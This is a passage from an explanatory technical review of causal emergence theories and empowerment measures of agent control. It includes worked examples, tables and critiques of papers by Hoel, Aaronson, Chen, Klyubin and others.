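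Another defence, in the 2017 article, is that nature may itself supply inputs spread evenly over macrostates. Aaronson replies that nature could supply many other distributions. An agent, however, chooses its own inputs. It can reasonably press the buttons with equal probability while it doesn't know what they do, but once it knows, it has no reason to keep pressing them at random. Channel capacity is then the better measure of its influence, and empowerment applies that measure to an agent's actions.

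Some philosophers object to the word "causal". According to the 2024 survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, Dewhurst argues that the theory concerns how people explain systems and doesn't reveal any new causal powers. This matters for the debate about reductionism, but an agent looking for a convenient description can accept Dewhurst's reading and still use the theory.

Coarseness can add real control when it is built into the device. The survey describes work by Chvykov and Hoel that extends effective information to continuous quantities and includes noise in the interventions as well as in their results. They compared a device that responds smoothly to its input with one that responds almost like a switch. The smooth device could score higher when there was little noise, and the switch-like device when there was more, which helps explain why digital circuits resist interference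 better than analogue ones. Aaronson's objection doesn't apply here, because replacing a dimmer with a switch changes the physical system, unlike grouping the dimmer's positions, which changes only its description.

### Ambiguous groupings and the order of operations

A description can also score well and still make bad predictions, even if one accepts equal probabilities at every level. Eberhardt and Lee (2022) argue in *Causal Emergence* that Hoel's method permits ambiguous interventions, and that its predictions can depend on whether one groups the states before or after skipping time steps.

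An invented pump illustrates both faults. Each minute it is running, starting or broken. Starting is the only risky stage.

| State now | Chance of running next | Chance of starting next | Chance of being broken next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Broken | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If an investigator sets the three states equally often, the next state is "running" 60% of the time and "broken" 40% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing the current state leaves an average uncertainty of 0.24 bits, all of it due to starting pumps. The full description therefore scores 0.73 bits.

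Running and starting pumps can be grouped together as "intact". By Hoel's rule, an intact pump has a 10% probability of breaking in the next minute, the average of 0% and 20%. Setting "intact" and "broken" equally often gives an entropy of 0.99 bits and a remaining uncertainty of 0.23 bits, so this description scores 0.76 bits. The other ways of grouping the states score 0.40 bits or less, so the method selects "intact or broken".

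Setting the pump to "intact" is an ambiguous intervention, because a running pump never breaks and a starting pump often does. The 10% figure comes from weighting both realizations equally, and nothing about the pump supports that weighting. An operator who can choose between leaving the pump running and restarting it needs this distinction, which the highest-scoring description discards.

Eberhardt and Lee also discuss LDL and HDL cholesterol. One referee doubted this example in a report the journal published. If the two kinds of cholesterol have opposite effects, merging them weakens the average effect, so a method that selects for strong effects should tend not to merge them. The score does fall when a grouping is ambiguous. With the pump, however, the penalty is smaller than the gain from evenly weighted macrostates, so the ambiguous description still scores higher.

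Another referee explained why this kind of averaging is worse than most. Researchers routinely average a drug's effect over patients who respond differently, and causal models can accommodate that. But causal models also assume that a variable's effect doesn't depend on how someone set it, and the effect of "intact" does depend on that.

The pump example also shows that predictions over time can depend on when the states are grouped. Suppose the operator wants to know the chance that an intact pump will be broken in two minutes. Following the full description for two minutes and then grouping the states gives 10%, the average of 0% for a running pump and 20% for a starting pump. Grouping the states first and applying the coarse rule twice gives 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

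| Minutes ahead | Chance of being broken, grouping last | Chance of being broken, grouping first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

The full description is right because a pump that survives its first minute is running, and a running pump is safe. The coarse description omits this and applies the average risk again every minute. *Causal Emergence* traces such problems to the averaging steps in Hoel's definitions and to a uniform distribution that is not part of the system being studied.

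One remedy is to allow a grouping only if microstates in the same macrostate have equal probabilities of moving to any given macrostate. The two orders of calculation then always agree, and an intervention on a macrostate has a definite effect on the next one. The eight-state machine passes this test because every state in A leads to A. The pump fails when described as intact or broken, so the full description has the highest remaining score, at 0.73 bits. Effective information then only ranks the descriptions that pass. The 2024 survey likewise concludes that maximizing effective information is not enough without further constraints.

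Even the ranking can mislead an agent if the modeller leaves states out, as Hoel allows. Leaving out the starting state gives a perfectly consistent description of the pump, in which running pumps keep running and broken pumps stay broken. This description scores 1 bit, more than any other description of the pump, but the operator can't learn anything from it about the danger of a restart.

### Other measures of causation

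Hoel thinks a stronger criticism than Aaronson's is that nobody has proved that effective information is the right measure of causation. Other measures might show no advantage for coarse descriptions. In *Consilience in Causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2025) therefore examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields.

They found that nearly all the measures combine two ingredients. The sufficiency of a cause *c* for an effect *e* is the probability of *e* when someone brings about *c*, or P(*e* | *c*). Its necessity is 1 − P(*e* | not *c*), which is high if *e* rarely happens without *c*. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, measured the strength of a cause by how much it raises the probability of the effect:

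P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*) = sufficiency + necessity − 1

Determinism and degeneracy are the counterparts of these ingredients in bits. Several measures that researchers had proposed independently turned out to be identical.

The main test used a model with sixteen microstates in two groups of eight. At every step the system moves from one group to the other, so the two-state summary is perfectly predictable. Comolatti and Hoel varied how random the individual moves were and how many of them converged on the same targets. They also tried three distributions of interventions. One gave every state equal probability, one matched how often the system visits each state in the long run, and one was limited to states similar to the current one.

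Every measure showed causal emergence in some cases, and it was greatest when the individual moves were noisy and convergent. In systems with no randomness, the detailed description usually scored higher. Effective information was the most conservative measure. A second model, built from noisy logic gates, gave broadly similar results.

The case with the most noise suggests why the result is so common. Suppose each of the sixteen microstates is equally likely to lead to any of the eight in the other group, and interventions are spread evenly over all sixteen. Setting the system to one particular microstate gives any target in the other group a 12.5% chance of coming next. Setting it to one of the other fifteen at random gives that target a 5.8% chance. Eells's measure is the difference, about 0.07. At the macro level, the next state is certain to be in the second group if the system starts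 in the first, and cannot be if it starts in the second, so the measure is 1.

The macro-level effect is a larger target, which explains much of this difference. Similarly, a forecast of rain somewhere in France tomorrow is more reliable than a forecast of rain in one village, though the forecaster knows no more about the weather. Effective information accounts for the target's size, and here it is 1 bit at both levels. Because the groups are the same size, spreading interventions evenly over the microstates also spreads them evenly over the groups, so the mismatch Aaronson identified doesn't arise.

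In this comparison, other measures also show causal emergence under all three distributions, so it isn't just a quirk of effective information or of equal probabilities. But the measures' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many of them rest on the same two ingredients. The comparison also doesn't test Eberhardt and Lee's objections. The groups in Comolatti and Hoel's main model are consistent by design, so grouping its states can't create the kind of ambiguity found in the pump.

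It also doesn't answer Aaronson's objection. The only exception that Comolatti and Hoel report is effective information calculated from the system's long-run frequencies, which showed no causal emergence on average. Calculated this way, effective information is the mutual information between successive states, so the data-processing inequality rules out any gain from moving to a coarser scale. Comolatti and Hoel reply that observed frequencies are a poor basis for measuring causation. If each logic gate in a ring copies the one before it and all start in the same state, their states never change, so the mutual information is zero even though each gate controls the next. This is a good reason to intervene rather than only observe, but the inequality also applies to interventions if both levels use the same ones.

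Hoel has since revised the theory. *Quantifying emergent complexity* presents the new version and concedes that the original could detect causal emergence only by assuming a uniform distribution, and that a theory of emergence should not depend on that assumption.

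## Whether a system has one best scale

The original theory of causal emergence selects a single description of a system, the one with the highest effective information. But people can usefully describe a computer by its logic gates, its machine code or its operating system. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, a post on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel writes that the search for a single scale had always bothered him. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) therefore revises the theory so that several scales can each contribute to how a system works.

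### Causal Emergence 2.0

The revised theory starts from sufficiency and necessity, the two ingredients that Comolatti and Hoel found in nearly all measures of causation. Hoel averages them over all of a system's transitions, setting each state equally often, and combines them in a score called CP, for "causal primitives":

CP = sufficiency + necessity − 1

He also uses a version based on determinism and degeneracy:

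CP = determinism − degeneracy = EI / log₂ *n*

This second version expresses effective information (EI) as a fraction of the maximum possible for a description with *n* states. The figures below use this version.

Hoel then merges states step by step, along a path from the full description to a coarse one. The total rise in CP along the path is the system's degree of causal emergence. The path ends at the description with the highest CP, or at the most detailed one if several tie. Every description on the path must also be consistent. To check this, Hoel starts the system in each possible state, follows it for five steps at both levels, and discards the coarse description if its predictions ever differ from the detailed ones. This test rules out describing the pump as "intact or broken".

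One of his examples has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. States 0 to 3 never change, while states 4 to 7 each lead at random to one of those same four. If someone sets all eight states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the current state leaves no uncertainty half the time and 2 bits the other half, or 1 bit on average. The effective information is therefore 2 bits, and CP is 2/3. Merging states 4 to 7 one at a time gives these results:

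| States merged | Number of states left | EI | CP | Gain in CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.00 bits | 0.67 | |
| 4 and 5 | 7 | 2.13 bits | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 | 2.25 bits | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 4 to 7 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 1 | 0.13 |
| 3 to 7 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 1 | 0 |

The only uncertainty is which of states 4 to 7 comes next, and grouping them into one macrostate removes it. Adding state 3 to that macrostate leaves CP at 1 but lowers the effective information, because fewer states remain. Both measures are therefore highest for the description with five states.

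The two measures disagree about another of Hoel's systems. It has two groups of four states, and each state leads at random to a member of its own group. The effective information is 1 bit for both the full description and the two-group summary, so the original theory finds no causal emergence, but CP rises from 1/3 to 1. The two groups are equal in size, so both levels use the same inputs. *Quantifying emergent complexity* therefore cites this case as evidence that the revised theory no longer depends on a particular choice of intervention probabilities.

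But the summary contains no more information than the full description. CP rises only because the divisor for the same one bit falls from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 2 = 1. The score measures how reliable a description's distinctions are, not how much control they offer. A perfect switch and a perfect dial with 256 settings both have a CP of 1, although the dial offers eight times as many bits. An agent that wants many options needs a score that includes the factor log₂ *n*, which the revision removes. Hoel allows restoring the factor when someone wants a single scale.

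### Emergent complexity

Hoel's measure of emergent complexity is the entropy of the gains along the path. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the total gain that comes from step *i*, then

emergent complexity = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Emergent complexity is zero if a single step produces the whole gain and log₂ *L* if *L* steps contribute equally. He compares two systems whose eight states end up in two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group are interchangeable, the last merger brings the largest gain, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, the gains peak earlier, and the emergent complexity is 2.56 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for six steps. The total gain in CP in the second system is only 0.13, so emergent complexity can be high even when the total gain is small.

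The measure gives the system in the table almost the highest possible score, which is odd because the system has only one natural grouping. Its three gains make up 27%, 34% and 39% of the total, so its emergent complexity is 1.57 bits, and the maximum for three steps is 1.58. The gain is spread over three steps because it takes three mergers to combine four interchangeable states. The path is also arbitrary, since any of six pairs could have been merged first.

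### Engineering a distribution of scales

In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) removed the dependence on a single path by calculating CP for every possible grouping of the states. They defined a grouping's gain as the amount by which its CP exceeds the highest CP among the finer descriptions it summarizes, and discarded groupings without a positive gain. In a five-state system with one source, a cycle of two states and two sinks, only 5 of the 52 possible descriptions remained, and the division into source, cycle and sinks had the largest gain.

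They also revised the measure of complexity so that it is high if the gains are spread over different levels of detail and also vary among groupings at the same level. Interchangeable groupings, such as the six pairs above, therefore lower it.

Searching every grouping soon becomes impractical, because eight states can already be grouped in 4,140 ways. For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel follow several promising sequences of mergers, choosing the merger with the highest CP at each step. Hoel had suggested another shortcut, estimating the gains from the singular values of the transition table, which indicate how well the system preserves differences between starting conditions. This method gave one contributing scale for the system with interchangeable states and three for the other.

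Jansma and Hoel grew networks of 40 nodes to control where the gains fall, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. A parameter α set how strongly new nodes preferred to attach to nodes that already had many links. With α below 1, the gains were concentrated near the full description. With α between 1 and 1.5, they shifted towards the coarsest descriptions. Complexity was highest near α = 1, which produces the networks usually called scale-free, where a few nodes have very many links.

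Jansma and Hoel's most precise designs use cycles. At each step the system stays where it is with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in its cycle with probability 0.8. Grouping only some of the states doesn't simplify such a cycle, but treating the whole cycle as one state removes all the uncertainty. Jansma and Hoel combined cycles with other simple parts to build seven-state systems in which only one of 877 descriptions contributes.

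This is an achievement in design, but the one contributing scale isn't necessarily the best one for an agent. Another of their examples is a system with two separate cycles of four states each. The full description has a CP of 0.76, and the summary that records only which cycle the system is in has a CP of 1. But an agent that can set the exact state has 2.28 bits of influence over the next state, compared with 1 bit for an agent that can only choose the cycle.

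Jansma and Hoel also dropped the consistency test, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results. The test does matter for the pump. Without it, the ambiguous description "intact or broken" would count as a contributing scale, because it raises CP from 0.46 to 0.76.

### The claim that control peaks in the middle

Hoel's revision gives up the search for a single best scale, but Chen (2025) claims in *A Law of Emergence* that one kind of system always has one. Chen considers grid systems in which each site influences only nearby sites. The macro-variables are averages over square blocks of width ℓ. An intervention sets a block's average and otherwise leaves its sites as random as possible. Chen measures the mutual information between this average and the average one time step later.

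According to Chen, two effects compete. Averaging over a larger block cancels more of the noise in individual sites. But influence travels at a limited speed, so a larger block responds less coherently within one time step. If *s*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the strength of the response and *d* the number of dimensions, the information per block is at least

½ log₂(1 + *C s*<sub>ℓ</sub>² ℓ<sup>*d*</sup>),

where *C* is a constant. The factor ℓ<sup>*d*</sup> comes from averaging and grows with block size. If *s*<sub>ℓ</sub> eventually shrinks fast enough, the expression rises and then falls, with a peak at some intermediate size.

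Chen tested this on the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each site points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. The grid had 64 by 64 sites and was kept near the temperature at which the magnet loses its overall direction. Each intervention set the block averages to −0.8, 0 or 0.8. After every site had on average one chance to flip, Chen sorted the new averages into low, middle and high. The last column of the table, which is not in Chen's paper, is the information per block multiplied by the number of blocks.

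| Block width | Number of blocks | Bits per block | Bits per block × number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.03 | 121 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0.20 | 202 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.69 | 175 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.32 | 84 |
| 16 | 16 | 1.46 | 23 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.08 | 4 |

Information per block peaks at a width of 16. But an agent that could set every block separately would care about the total information across blocks, which peaks at a width of 2 if the blocks respond independently.

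The proof shows that a lower bound on the information has a peak. This doesn't establish that the information itself must have one, because a quantity can keep rising while a lower bound on it falls. Chen claims only that the peak in the bound is "a strong indicator" of a peak in the information.

The assumption that larger blocks respond more weakly is also doubtful. The intervention sets every site in the block at once, so no signal has to cross the block. However large the block is, each interior site is surrounded by sites that the same intervention has set. Larger blocks have a smaller share of their sites at the edges, so their response should become steadier. Chen's appendix gives the approximation *s*<sub>ℓ</sub> ≈ 1 − *c*/ℓ², which rises towards 1 as blocks grow, and with that formula the lower bound never falls.

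The published pseudocode gives every block the same target, so the physical experiment is identical at every width and only the size of the blocks used to read the result changes. With this design, slow signals cannot explain why the largest blocks, at width 32, do worse.

A shortage of data might explain it. Suppose each block had its own random target and Chen estimated the information separately for each of the 60 runs. A grid of four blocks would often miss one of the three targets, so even perfect control would appear to give only 1.13 bits on average, with a standard error of 0.05. Chen reports 1.08 bits, with the same standard error. This is only a conjecture, since the pseudocode pools the runs. It also doesn't explain why Chen found peaks at widths of 8 and about 4 at two other temperatures, though the paper gives no detailed figures for them.

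Chen's other test simulated 400 ant-like agents that leave and follow chemical trails. The information was 0.63 bits at width 1, 0.86 at width 8, and between 0.72 and 0.76 at the other four widths. The value at width 8 exceeds each of its neighbours by only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. Since Chen compared six widths, one could easily stand out this much by chance. The rise from width 1 to width 8 is about three standard errors, so there is better evidence that single sites are a poor scale than that an intermediate scale is best.

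### What a usable description needs

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, reject the idea that one scale is best for every purpose. They use category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps, to compare theories of emergence. In their framework, a coarse-graining shows emergence if it preserves the structure the investigator requires, does more than relabel the states, and improves a property chosen in advance. An investigator who chooses a different property or requires different structure may therefore select a different description.

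Liu and Zhang reduced two networks of 450 nodes to nine nodes each, one for each community. In the network with loosely connected communities, link density rose from 0.02 to 0.75, and measures of efficiency and clustering also rose. All three fell in the other network, whose communities form a ring. They caution that even the increases don't prove that communication improved, because a link between communities means something different from a link between individual nodes.

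High effective information alone doesn't make a coarse-graining usable. The coarse description must also be at least approximately consistent with the detailed one, and a macrostate should predict its microstates to a chosen accuracy.

For an agent, consistency is the more important of these two requirements. In the eight-state system from the table, someone who knows only that the state is between 4 and 7 has a one in four chance of guessing it. That matters a lot to someone who wants to reconstruct the exact state, but it makes no difference to an agent that values those four states equally.

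Liu and Zhang acknowledge that their framework can't determine which property matters. Unless investigators can independently justify their choice of property, the result may only show that their preferred description does well on their preferred measure.

### Time horizon and available actions

The best scale can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. In the system with two cycles, setting the exact state gives 2.28 bits of influence over the state one step later, 1.26 bits five steps later, and 1.03 bits ten steps later. Choosing only the cycle gives 1 bit at every horizon. An agent that cares about the next step should therefore track the exact state, while one that plans ten steps ahead loses just 0.03 bits of influence by tracking only the cycle.

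Chen studied a single time step but expects the best block size to depend on the horizon. The argument about slow signals would hold for an agent that can act on only part of a region, such as someone with one small heater in the corner of a hall. In ten minutes the heater may warm the corner but hardly affect the hall's average temperature. If heat spreads by diffusion, it takes about four times as long to reach twice as far, so the hall's average becomes a better target as the horizon lengthens. Someone with heaters under the whole floor could control that average much sooner.

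The best scale also depends on how precisely the agent can act. *Causal Geometry* (Chvykov and Hoel, 2020) argues that the most informative model is the one that best matches the available interventions. In its example, a person sets a dimmer with some error, and the lamp's brightness also varies at any given setting. By the paper's approximate formula, a dimmer whose brightness rises evenly carries about 2.5 bits if both errors are 3% of the full range and the person uses all positions equally. If both errors grow to about 9%, this falls to 1 bit, which the person could get by using only the two ends. With larger errors, the intermediate positions are no longer worth distinguishing, but a person with a steadier hand could use them on the same dimmer.

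## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions can determine

To calculate effective information, an investigator imagines setting a system to any of its states. Real agents rarely have that much control. Someone operating an unfamiliar machine, for example, can press its buttons but can't rearrange its parts. Empowerment therefore takes the agent's own actions as inputs and its later sensor readings as outputs. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a goal for any animal or robot that has no more specific one, with the slogan "everything else being equal, keep your options open." An agent could also try to choose its variables by finding the description of the world that gives it the most empowerment.

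### Actions, sensors and time horizon

Suppose the world is in state *r*, the agent carries out a sequence *A* of *n* actions, and *S* is its sensor reading afterwards. Its *n*-step empowerment is the channel capacity from *A* to *S*:

empowerment(*r*) = max I(*A*;*S* | *r*), over all probabilities *p*(*a*) of the action sequences.

These probabilities need not match how the agent behaves, because empowerment measures what it could do. Empowerment is zero if the agent's choice makes no difference to the reading. If each action sequence fully determines the reading, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

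An agent's sensors determine which outcomes count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or with the right counts as one outcome if the agent senses only which page is open, but as two if it also feels its hands move. An effect the agent never perceives, even indirectly, adds nothing to its empowerment.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured the effect of adding a sensor. Their agent lives on an endless grid and can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. They then put a box on the grid.

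| | Agent senses only its own position | Agent also senses the box's position |
|---|---|---|
| Box can't move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An immovable box slightly lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks a few paths, whether or not the agent can sense it. A box the agent can push raises empowerment by up to 1.86 bits, but only if the agent can sense where the box ends up. Two routes to the same cell then count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places.

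Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. In a maze of 100 cells, the agent could reach 11 to 46 cells in five moves, depending on where it started. Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. But with a long enough horizon, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is the same everywhere and no longer helps it decide where to go. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods": an agent that can sense and do everything finds no place better than another.

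### One hundred actions, two outcomes

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) explains why the definition uses the best action probabilities instead of equal ones. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If it chooses among them with equal probability, it reaches state 2 only 1% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.056 nats (the paper gives about 0.05), where a nat is about 1.44 bits. But the agent can choose either state. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information rises to its maximum of ln 2 nats (about 0.69), which is exactly 1 bit.

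Researchers usually find the best probabilities with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts with equal probabilities and works out how often each outcome would occur overall, *p*(*s*). For each action, it then measures how far that action's outcomes differ from this overall pattern:

*d*(*a*) = Σ<sub>s</sub> *p*(*s*|*a*) ln [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)].

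Next it multiplies the probability of each action by e<sup>*d*(*a*)</sup> and divides by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Actions with unusual outcomes become more likely. The algorithm repeats these steps until the mutual information stops rising noticeably. In the example, one round is enough:

| | Each of the 99 actions | The last action |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
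| *d*(*a*) | ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 | ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 |
| Probability × e<sup>*d*(*a*)</sup> | 0.0101 | 1 |
| After dividing by the total, 2 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Noise makes the search longer. If the last action worked only half the time and otherwise led to state 1, the algorithm would need several rounds to approach the best solution. In that solution, the agent would take the last action 40% of the time, and the capacity would be 0.32 bits.

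Equal probabilities become more misleading as the horizon grows. In another example from Jung and colleagues, the agent has two actions, and from a certain starting state one leads into a trap state and the other avoids it. Over five steps, 31 of the 32 possible sequences end in the trap. With equal probabilities, the agent appears to have the equivalent of 1.1 options, but the capacity still corresponds to two.

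### Continuous actions and the need for noise

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and the computation in each round of Jung and colleagues' version grows with the square of that number. Continuous quantities cause a further problem. An agent that could set and read back a real number exactly would have infinite empowerment, because it could store unlimited information in the digits.

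One later approximation, which Salge and colleagues describe, treats the sensor reading as a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise, *S* = *TA* + *Z*. It also limits the power of the actions, meaning their average squared size. A change of coordinates then splits the problem into separate channels. If channel *i* has gain *g*<sub>i</sub> relative to the noise and receives power *P*<sub>i</sub>, empowerment in bits is

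max Σ<sub>i</sub> ½ log₂(1 + *g*<sub>i</sub>*P*<sub>i</sub>), with the powers adding up to at most *P*.

The solution, known as water-filling, gives power to the strongest channels first. Suppose two channels have gains of 4 and 0.5. An agent with a total power of 1 should put all of it into the first, which gives 1.16 bits. The second is worth using only if the total exceeds 1.75, so a weaker agent loses nothing by ignoring that direction of movement. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) also uses Gaussian approximations, but replaces the linear function with neural networks.

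The modeller still has to decide how much noise to assume. Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in a single swing. An agent that always chose the action leading to the highest three-step empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it, almost as directly as a controller designed for that purpose. But the simulated pendulum was deterministic, so they had to add noise and found a suitable amount by trial and error. If there is too little noise, every action has a distinct outcome and every state looks equally good, while too much noise prevents the agent from telling its actions apart.

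Dividing a continuous reading into bins is another way to make this choice, and it can create false differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 while the modeller rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. The agent therefore appears more empowered at 1.5, though the line is the same everywhere.

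### Merging outcomes cannot raise empowerment

The box example suggests a general rule. An agent that stops tracking the box replaces a detailed reading, *S*, with a summary of it, *Z*, and its empowerment falls or stays the same. The proof takes two steps. Let *p*\* be the action probabilities that work best for the summary. By the data-processing inequality, *Z* carries no more information about the actions than *S* does under the same probabilities. And the information in *S* under *p*\* can't exceed the maximum over all probabilities, so

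capacity to *Z* = I<sub>p\*</sub>(*A*;*Z*) ≤ I<sub>p\*</sub>(*A*;*S*) ≤ capacity to *S*.

The two capacities are equal if the merged readings provide the same evidence about the actions. An agent can therefore ignore detail that it doesn't influence, but it gains no empowerment by doing so.

Merging actions doesn't raise the capacity either, for the same reason that grouping states couldn't in the eight-state machine. When the available actions have equal probabilities, grouping the 99 actions into one raises the score from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, but the capacity is 1 bit either way.

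An agent that chose its variables by empowerment alone would therefore never prefer a coarser description (such as temperature) to the finest one available (such as a complete record of the molecules), though it might be indifferent between them.

The proof covers summaries of what the agent already senses, but not changes to the sensor. Suppose an action adds the same amount, with variance 1, to two signals, and the agent reads each signal with independent noise of variance 1. The two readings together carry ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. A single sensor that adds the signals before noise of variance 1 enters would carry ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits. Adding the original two readings together afterwards would still give 0.79 bits, so the gain comes entirely from the better sensor.

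### A price for each distinction

A coarser variable can be the better choice when distinctions are penalized. Suppose a radiator has four settings, and an hour later a thermometer reads cold, cool, warm or hot. Setting 1 leads to "cold" 60% of the time and "cool" 40% of the time, and setting 2 does the reverse. Settings 3 and 4 do the same with "warm" and "hot". Suppose also that we subtract 0.1 bits for each reading the agent distinguishes, because the agent has to store and process it.

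| Readings the agent distinguishes | Empowerment | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, cool, warm, hot | 1.03 bits | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Cold, cool, warm-or-hot | 1.01 bits | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| Cold-or-cool, warm-or-hot | 1 bit | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| No distinction | 0 bits | 0.1 | −0.10 |

The two-value variable scores highest because the finer distinctions add only 0.03 bits of control and incur a penalty of 0.2 bits. The agent should keep all four values if the penalty is below about 0.014 bits per reading, and stop measuring the temperature if it is above 1 bit. The best level therefore depends on the penalty as well as the radiator, and the agent needs a way to convert the resources it uses into bits. The trade-off parameter in the causal information bottleneck raises the same difficulty.

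In the first paper on empowerment, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv evolved sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Each sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and reported which was strongest. A sensor's score was the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each point. At the source, the best sensor gave the agent 4.32 bits of empowerment, the maximum for 20 points. Twenty cells to the right of the source and twenty above it, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits, as much as seven perfectly reliable readings would. Sensors that evolved near the source captured roughly where the agent was relative to it, while those that evolved further away captured only the direction of the source.

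This does change the level of description, but the penalty was too small to outweigh any substantial loss of empowerment. An agent far from the source can't move far enough in four steps to benefit from a detailed sensor, so the penalty removed the points that added almost nothing.

### Limits on memory and on actions

An agent must also decide what to remember about its present situation. Suppose a button toggles a lamp. An agent that doesn't know whether the lamp is on or off, and considers the two equally likely, has no empowerment over it, because the lamp is equally likely to end up lit whether or not the agent presses the button. Once the agent knows the lamp's current state, it has 1 bit of empowerment.

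Salge and colleagues set out a rule for such cases, which they trace to work by Klyubin and others in 2008. The agent should choose the lowest-entropy summary of the present state that keeps its average empowerment at the maximum. For the toggle, this means remembering whether the lamp is on and forgetting its colour. More knowledge of the present never lowers average empowerment, so only the entropy requirement favours simpler summaries. Because the rule allows no loss of empowerment, the agent would have to keep a million details even if each added only a trace of control.

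Limiting how many action sequences an agent can remember can reduce its empowerment. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv studied a grid agent with four moves. In one room, it had 64 three-step sequences but only 16 end points. With 4 bits of memory, enough for 16 sequences, their method kept one route to each end point, and the agent lost no empowerment. With room for only 12 sequences, the method dropped the four end points that the agent could reach by the most routes.

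The method uses the information bottleneck to group sequences with similar outcomes, then keeps the most typical member of each group. In a larger example, it kept 4 of 4,096 six-step sequences, and each of the four was the only route to its end point. These end points aren't necessarily useful. In a world without noise, any four distinct end points give exactly 2 bits, so empowerment is the same for every such set, and which set is kept must depend on the details of the algorithm. In a test with four rooms, the method didn't reliably keep one route into each room.

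The memory limit determined how many options the method kept, and noise improved its choice of which ones. When each move had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the method preferred end points that were far apart, since a random move might otherwise take the agent to the wrong one. Its selections then looked more like the regions a person would divide the space into.

Limiting memory also reduces the computation needed for planning. Anthony and colleagues built 15-step sequences in three stages of five steps, keeping 16 sequences after each stage. This reduced the search from about a billion sequences to 33,792. The agent still reached distant points in each of the four main directions, but the method does not calculate the agent's full 15-step empowerment.

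### Energy per bit

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring empowerment per joule. They divide the mutual information between actions and observations by the expected energy the actions use, and take the highest ratio that any choice of action probabilities can achieve. They prefer to report a curve of the greatest empowerment available at each limit on energy use, because the ratio can become meaningless when an action such as waiting uses almost no energy.

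An energy budget changes which outcomes are worth distinguishing. Suppose, for example, that an agent has four actions, each with a different result. Two of the actions use 1 joule each, and the other two use 10 joules each.

| Average energy budget | Share of expensive actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 joule | 0 | 1 bit |
| 2 joules | 1/9 | 1.50 bits |
| 5.5 joules | 1/2 | 2 bits |

With a budget of 1 joule, the agent can never take the high-energy actions, so a variable with two values describes everything it can bring about. With 5.5 joules, the variable needs all four values.

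This approach doesn't settle how finely the agent should measure the results. Takahashi and Hayashi require researchers to fix the resolution, noise and time horizon in advance, and to use the same conventions for every system they compare. Their benchmark, Landauer's principle, sets a very low minimum energy for information, equivalent to about 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits per joule at room temperature, which is far more efficient than any existing hardware. If information took only that much energy, an agent would rarely save much by merging outcomes. In practice, the savings depend on the resources used by its actual sensors, motors, memory and computing.

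### Choosing which part of the state to control

An agent can also limit its attention directly. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use a matrix *C* to represent the part of the state an agent seeks to control. The agent therefore senses *Y* = *CX* plus noise instead of the full state *X*. They calculate empowerment with the linear approximation and water-filling, treating the effects of other agents' actions as additional noise.

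In one simulation, 125 agents moved at constant speed and tended to align with their neighbours, like birds in a flock. Each agent could steer, and *C* selected only its own heading. When the agents did not try to maximize empowerment, they soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

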